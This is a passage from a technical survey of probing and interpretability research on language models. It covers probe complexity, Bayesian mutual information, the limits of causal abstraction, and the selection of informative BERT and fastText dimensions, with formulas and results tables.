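BERT was known for its results on demanding tasks such as question answering, and Pimentel and colleagues argued that "toyish" probing tasks hide its advantage. They proposed full dependency parsing, in which the probe finds the head of every word in a sentence. Their probe was a standard parser without the component that reads the sentence as a sequence. It scored pairs of words using only their two vectors, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to be in the vectors already. For the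 complexity measure, they shuffled the heads within each sentence.

The table gives hypervolumes under this memorisation measure, with BERT first and fastText second.

| Language | Parts of speech | Dependency labels | Full parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
| English | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
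| Marathi | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
| Turkish | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.39 / 0.35 |

BERT's lead is largest on parsing in every language except Marathi, where fastText is slightly ahead. The small Marathi treebank may not have enough training words for a parser to learn to use BERT's vectors. Even on parsing, a harder task, the simplest probes do best with one-hot codes when complexity is measured by the nuclear norm.

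The argument for harder tasks is partly circular. Pimentel and colleagues expected BERT to encode more syntax than fastText, and when it didn't do better on a task, they attributed the result to the task. If a probing task counts as good only when BERT does better, then BERT's results on it can't be evidence that BERT encodes more syntax. The lookup table better supports the argument, because it shows without reference to BERT that most of the labelling requires no context.

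### Limiting the data instead of the probe

In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), Pimentel and Cotterell disagreed with their own earlier call for harder tasks. They argued that the tasks had looked easy because the probes had so much training data, and proposed defining ease of extraction by how much a probe can learn from a limited number of examples. Williams commented on the paper but did not co-write it.

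Ordinary mutual information can't express this, because it assumes that the true probabilities are known. Xu and colleagues had relaxed the assumption in 2020 with V-information, which counts only what a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{V}$ can extract. In terms of cross-entropy, it is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T)=\inf_{q\in\mathcal V}H_q(T)-\inf_{q\in\mathcal V}H_q(T\mid R)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes, the formula doesn't count information that no linear probe can extract. But it uses the best probe in the family, however much data it would take to find that probe.

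Bayesian mutual information adds the data. It describes an agent that starts with a prior over probes and updates it on a dataset $d_N$ of $N$ labelled examples:

$$I_\theta(R\to T\mid d_N)=H_\theta(T\mid d_N)-H_\theta(T\mid R,d_N)$$

The first term is the agent's average surprise at the correct label when it hasn't seen the vector, and the second is its average surprise when it has. The agent supplies the predictions, but the average is over the labels that really occur, so false beliefs raise the agent's average surprise.

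Pimentel and Cotterell illustrated this with two independent variables, each taking one of several values with equal probability. With four values, knowing one variable says nothing about the other, so the mutual information is zero. Their agent wrongly believes that the two tend to match. Before seeing any data, it gives the matching value a probability of 2/5 and each of the others 1/5. Without the second variable, it correctly gives each value 1/4, at a cost of 2 bits. With it, the expected cost is

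$$\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac52+\tfrac34\log_2 5\approx 2.07 \text{ bits}$$

The Bayesian mutual information is therefore about −0.07 bits, so the agent would have predicted better without the extra variable. The agent would have expected a gain of about 0.08 bits based on its own beliefs.

The data-processing inequality does not hold for Bayesian mutual information, so BERT can make information available that the agent could not have extracted from the raw sentence. With unlimited data, and under some regularity conditions, Bayesian mutual information converges to V-information for the agent's family of probes. If that family contains the true distribution, it converges to ordinary mutual information, and the April paper's theorem applies again. Representations differ in how fast Bayesian mutual information rises toward its limit as the agent sees more data.

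Description length is closely related to Bayesian mutual information. The online code adds up the agent's surprise at each new label, so the total keeps increasing as the dataset grows. Bayesian mutual information has a separate value for each dataset size, and these values level off with more data.

Pimentel and Cotterell plotted these curves for Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish, using 50 dataset sizes that ranged from a single example to the whole treebank. Exact Bayesian updating is impractical for neural networks, so they trained ordinary probes with up to two hidden layers and used weight decay in place of the prior. For the baseline without vectors, they counted labels.

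In English, labels were easiest to extract from ALBERT. Random vectors did much worse than fastText at first but nearly caught up with enough data, as they should, since both only identify the word. In the other languages, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText on parts of speech. On English dependency labels, BERT and its variants had negative information with few examples because the probes overfitted the representations' many dimensions, while fastText was already useful.

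Even part-of-speech labelling was hard with little data, and Pimentel and Cotterell concluded that one needs harder tasks only if one's measure of complexity "is not nuanced enough". That seems right for ease of learning, but a learning curve can't make part-of-speech labelling a test of sentence structure, and testing that structure was the other reason for proposing parsing. The curves also depend on a prior, as do the description lengths that *Pareto Probing* had criticised. The prior matters most when data is scarce, which is also when the differences between representations are most visible.

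Researchers have not settled on one way to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends using simple probes where possible and comparing them with probes trained on random representations, and it gives description length as an option for weighing the two. The one-hot results are a reason to make the comparison with random representations even when the probe is simple.

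### The same problem in causal tests

Probes can find information that a network never uses. Causal abstraction, the framework behind the "Kristi gave it to" test, is supposed to avoid this by intervening on a network to check whether it implements an algorithm. If Juana and Kristi have just found a mango, the word after "Kristi gave it to" should be "Juana". A simple algorithm for this stores whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether a language model implements it, researchers run the model on this text and on another in which the first-named person is the giver. They then replace the part of the first run's internal state that supposedly stores the giver's position with the same part from the second run. If the model implements the algorithm, it should now output "Kristi".

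Researchers don't know in advance where a model stores such a variable, so they train an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the model's internal state in new coordinates. They then swap some of those coordinates and map the result back. The score is the percentage of swaps after which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

In July 2025, Sutter and colleagues, including Pimentel, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, every network matches every algorithm for its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

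- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different internal states in every layer.
- In every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is the April paper's uniqueness assumption, and it has a similar effect here. If every state identifies its input, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. For each swap, it looks up the output the algorithm would give and returns a state that produces the same output. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

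The experiments covered a case that the theorem does not, because the language models with random weights that reached 100% on the name task violate its fifth assumption. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest sizes learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn it around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely.

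Sutter and colleagues called this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but unrestricted maps make the test uninformative, and there is no principled way to choose a level of complexity between the two. They compared it to the dispute over probe complexity, which they thought the probing literature had never resolved. They found the linear results intuitively more convincing but could not justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did.

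In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accepted the theorem but replied that implementing an algorithm is a weaker property than being explained by it. A good explanation should predict what a system does with new inputs. If a general algorithm for comparing pairs explains how a child judges whether two pairs of pictured faces show the same relation, the child should also be able to judge pairs of arrows. An arbitrary map between the system and the algorithm gives no reason to expect this.

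One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports the reply. The learned maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. Geiger and colleagues also wrote that flexible networks had been unable to learn the required maps, but this is true of only one of the algorithms, which copies the first input. For the others, the maps were often close to perfect.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) identified a problem with linear maps, which the theorem does not cover. They tested for a rule that English doesn't have, by which men take singular verbs and women plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). A model's vectors may contain one direction that separates male from female subjects and an unrelated one that makes a plural verb more likely. A linear map can combine the two in a single coordinate, so that swapping in a female subject's value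 changes the verb. Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map exists whenever the two groups are far enough apart and compact enough along the first direction.

They found these false features in Pythia 1B with maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations researchers normally use. Pure rotations had weaker and less consistent effects, though a similar theorem covers them under stricter conditions.

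The carried digit in two-digit addition is a more worrying case, because a researcher might expect a model to compute it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the group could not find it with rotations but could with the slightly more flexible maps. When they deleted the two dimensions involved, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so those dimensions seem to contribute little to addition, unless other parts of the model made up for the loss. The map had passed its test on held-out sums, so testing whether it generalised to new examples of the same kind was not enough to reveal this problem.

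## October 2020 onwards: finding which dimensions carry the information

Accuracy, mutual information and the Pareto hypervolume each score a whole vector. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) studied where in the vector the information lies. They called the usual practice of testing only whether a probe can predict a property extrinsic probing. Intrinsic probing also identifies which of the vector's numbers, or dimensions, the probe needs. The encoding of a verb's tense, for example, is focal if a few of BERT's 768 dimensions are enough to predict it, and dispersed if the probe needs hundreds.

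### The cost of searching

Suppose a researcher wants the best set $C$ of at most $k$ dimensions. Writing $h_C$ for the part of the vector that keeps only those dimensions, and $v$ for the correct value of the property, the task is to find

$$C^\star = \underset{|C|\le k}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_{\theta_C}\left(v^{(n)} \mid h_C^{(n)}\right)$$

where the sum runs over held-out words. The parameters $\theta_C$ carry a subscript because an ordinary probe needs new training for every set of dimensions. There are about $10^{79}$ ways to choose 50 dimensions out of 768, so nobody can try them all.

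A greedy search takes much less computation. It trains 768 probes on one dimension each and keeps the best dimension, then trains 767 probes that each add one more, and so on. For 50 dimensions, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues estimate that this means training about 38,400 networks (50 times 768). The exact total is 37,175, since the pool of candidates shrinks by one at each step, but that is still far too many networks to train for one property in one language.

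### One Gaussian for each value

Their solution was a probe that needs training only once. For each value of a property, such as past or present for tense, it fits a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the vectors of the training words with that value. Each Gaussian has a mean $\mu_v$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$, which records how much each dimension varies and how each pair varies together. The probe also stores how common each value is, $p(v)$.

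To get the Gaussian for a subset of dimensions, one simply deletes the other dimensions' entries from the mean and their rows and columns from the covariance matrix. Bayes' rule then turns the Gaussians into a prediction:

$$p(v \mid h_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal N(h_C \mid \mu_{v,C}, \Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal N(h_C \mid \mu_{v',C}, \Sigma_{v',C})}$$

Suppose past and present are equally common and that, on one dimension, past-tense verbs centre on 1 and present-tense verbs on −1, both with a variance of 1. A verb with the value 0.5 is about 2.7 times as likely under the past-tense curve as under the present-tense curve, so the probe gives past tense a probability of 73%.

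The greedy search now only has to evaluate this formula. At each step it adds the dimension that most improves the probability of the correct labels in the validation data, up to 50 dimensions. The final scores come from a separate test set. All the experiments together took less than three days on a single graphics processor.

Estimating the covariance is the hard part. For BERT, each matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, while some values have only a few hundred training words. With fewer words than dimensions, the data don't vary at all in some directions, and the Gaussian formula breaks down. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore put a prior on the covariance, called an inverse-Wishart distribution. For $N$ words and $d$ dimensions, and leaving out a small term for the mean, their settings give

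$$\Sigma_v = \frac{\Lambda_0 + S_v}{N + 2d + 4}$$

Here $S_v$ sums the words' squared deviations from their mean and the products of deviations for each pair of dimensions. $\Lambda_0$ is a diagonal matrix of each dimension's variance. Adding it ensures some variance in every direction.

For BERT, the $2d+4$ in the denominator is 1,540, so the estimated variances are too small for any value with few examples, which makes the probe overconfident. For example, the Basque comitative case (roughly "with") has 383 training words, and the formula shrinks its variances to about a fifth of those in the data.

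### The score and the results

The score starts from the April paper's lower bound on mutual information. True information can't fall when one adds a dimension, but the estimate can, because the probe may model the new dimension badly. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore credited each set with the best estimate for any subset of it, and divided by the entropy so that they could compare properties:

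$$\mathrm{LBNMI}(C) = \max_{C'\subseteq C}\frac{H(V)-H_q(V\mid h_{C'})}{H(V)}$$

A score of 0 means that the probe found no information, and 1 means that it found all of it. In Latin, the probe's accuracy was slightly over 65%, about the same as guessing the most common value every time, and its normalised score was roughly zero.

They probed fastText and the last layer of multilingual BERT in 36 languages for attributes such as tense, case, number and gender. On average, about 10 dimensions were enough for fastText and about 35 for BERT, and adding more improved the results little. With two dimensions, fastText scored 0.306, around twice BERT's score, but the gap shrank to 0.053 with 50 dimensions. In the Indic languages, BERT scored higher than fastText even with two dimensions.

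They concluded that fastText is more focal than BERT. It is in absolute numbers, with 10 dimensions against BERT's 35, but fastText vectors have only 300 dimensions, so the shares of the vector are similar: 3.3% for fastText and 4.6% for BERT.

English tense is an example of a focal encoding. When Torroba Hennigen and colleagues plotted verbs by BERT's two most informative dimensions, past and present formed two largely separate clouds. The clouds were further apart for fastText. The form of a verb usually marks its tense, as in "walked", so a type-level embedding like fastText can do well. At 50 dimensions, BERT beat fastText only on animacy, gender and number. Number sometimes requires context, since "make" is singular in "I make" and plural in "they make".

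### When the vectors are not Gaussian

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that the vectors are unlikely to follow a Gaussian distribution. They found two fastText dimensions that are informative about number in Portuguese but that their probe had passed over because the joint distribution does not fit a Gaussian. For grammatical case, the raw estimates began to fall after a certain number of dimensions. The score is still a valid lower bound, but the count of dimensions is less reliable, because the search may stop improving when the Gaussian fit is poor, even if the remaining dimensions carry more information.

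Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, which Williams also co-wrote, dropped the Gaussian assumption. They trained a single linear probe to work with any subset. During training, they repeatedly drew random sets of dimensions, set all the others to zero and adjusted the probe to predict the label from what remained. The set is the "latent variable". A distribution $q$ over sets, which the training also adjusts, determines how often each dimension comes up. The objective is a lower bound on the log-likelihood summed over all possible sets:

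$$\log p_\theta(v\mid h)\;\geq\;\mathbb E_{C\sim q}\left[\log p_\theta(v,C\mid h)\right]+H(q)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ rewards variety, which keeps the training from settling on one set. The better of their two versions first draws the size of the set, with every size equally likely, so the probe is trained on small sets as well as large ones.

They compared probes on 29 combinations of language and attribute, using 100 random sets of BERT dimensions for each set size below 768. They trained the linear baseline on the full vector and set dimensions to zero only at test time. The table gives averages, with information as a fraction of the label entropy.

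| Dimensions | Information: latent-variable | Information: linear | Information: Gaussian | Accuracy: latent-variable | Accuracy: Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | −0.28 | −0.15 | 66% | 69% |
| 50 | 0.18 | −0.18 | −1.20 | 73% | 80% |
| 100 | 0.31 | −0.06 | −3.97 | 78% | 84% |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.24 | −61.70 | 86% | 88% |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.59 | −413.80 | 92% | 88% |
| 768 | 0.71 | 0.78 | −1067.08 | 93% | 87% |

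The Gaussian probe is the most accurate of the three up to 250 dimensions, but its information estimates are implausible because it is sometimes very confident in a wrong label, and each such mistake lowers the estimate by many bits. A few extremely bad results also dominate its averages. At 50 dimensions, the latent-variable probe had the higher information estimate in only 58% of comparisons. When each probe chose its own dimensions greedily, the Gaussian was slightly ahead for small sets and far behind for larger ones. The 2020 results at two or ten dimensions are therefore more trustworthy than those near 50.

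The new probe extracts less information than probes trained for a single subset of dimensions, because it uses the same weights for every subset. For six attributes, Stańczak and colleagues were able to train a separate probe for each subset. At 50 dimensions, the separate probes extracted 0.36 of the entropy, and the shared probe extracted 0.21.

### Dependence on the axes

Even a perfect probe would give an answer that depends on the coordinate system. Take a vector with two dimensions. The first, $x_1$, is 1 for past tense and −1 for present, with both equally common. The second, $x_2$, is 1 or −1 at random. The first dimension carries the whole bit of information about tense, and the second carries none. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

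$$y_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad y_2=\frac{x_2-x_1}{\sqrt2}$$

Half the time, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have opposite signs, so $y_1$ is zero and carries no information about tense. Otherwise, the sign of $y_1$ determines the tense. It therefore carries half a bit, and so does $y_2$. Together they still carry the full bit, because $x_1=(y_1-y_2)/\sqrt2$. The rotation has changed a focal encoding into a dispersed one without adding or losing information. A linear probe on the whole vector would do equally well before and after the rotation.

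Stańczak and colleagues found that the 30 most informative BERT dimensions for number overlap significantly across Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic. This is good evidence that the languages share an encoding, but not that BERT's original axes are special. If the same direction in BERT's vectors marks plurals in Russian and English, both languages will also favour the same dimensions after any rotation. Other axes can also be more useful. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image network, principal components (rotated axes chosen to capture the most variation) explain the embeddings better than single neurons do.

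Recent work on language models gives more support to interpreting single neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated as a working hypothesis that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In this work, a neuron is a hidden unit inside a layer, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) define it in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The network applies a non-linear function to each of these units separately, which gives their axes a special status. The dimensions that the 2020 probe selected are coordinates of BERT's output vector, where many units' contributions add up, so the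 new findings don't directly apply to them.

### Information present and information used

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues looked for dimensions that correlate with a property, but BERT may not use those dimensions when it predicts words. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested this by changing the selected dimensions and observing the output.

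They compared three ways of ranking multilingual BERT's dimensions: by the Gaussian probe's greedy order, by the size of the weights in a linear probe, and without a probe. The third method averages the vectors for each value, such as singular and plural, and ranks dimensions by how far apart the averages are.

They first separated the quality of a probe's ranking of dimensions from the quality of the probe itself. In some cases, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with randomly chosen dimensions than the linear probe was with the dimensions it ranked highest. The Gaussian probe was also less selective in Hewitt and Liang's sense, so part of its accuracy came from memorising words. But its ranking was good for small sets of dimensions, since even the linear probe did better with the first few dimensions in the Gaussian probe's ranking than with the first few in its own.

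The obvious intervention, setting dimensions to zero, had little effect. In most cases, Antverg and Belinkov could erase about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 without changing the error rate. They had more success shifting the selected dimensions from the average for one value $z$ towards the average for another, $z'$:

$$h_C \leftarrow h_C + \alpha_C\left(\bar h_{z'}-\bar h_z\right)_C$$

The factor $\alpha$ is larger for dimensions higher in the ranking. A shift counts as a success if the model outputs the same word with a different value, such as "made" for "makes". Shifting 50 dimensions for Spanish gender in layer 2 succeeded for 37% of words, while zeroing the same 50 never succeeded.

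The table shows success rates in the last layer at the point where changing more dimensions stopped helping, with the number of dimensions in brackets.

| Property | Gaussian ranking | Linear ranking | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 41% (120) | 51% (60) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 16% (140) | 23% (150) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 16% (110) | 26% (130) | 35% (60) |

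Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a vector encodes and the information the model uses overlap but are not the same, and that the method without a probe is best at finding the information the model uses. But the test favours that method, because the intervention moves each dimension in proportion to the difference between the averages, and the method selects the dimensions where this difference is largest. The comparison between the two probes is fairer. The linear ranking had the higher success rate in eight of the nine combinations of property and layer, even though the Gaussian ranking had been better at picking small sets for prediction.
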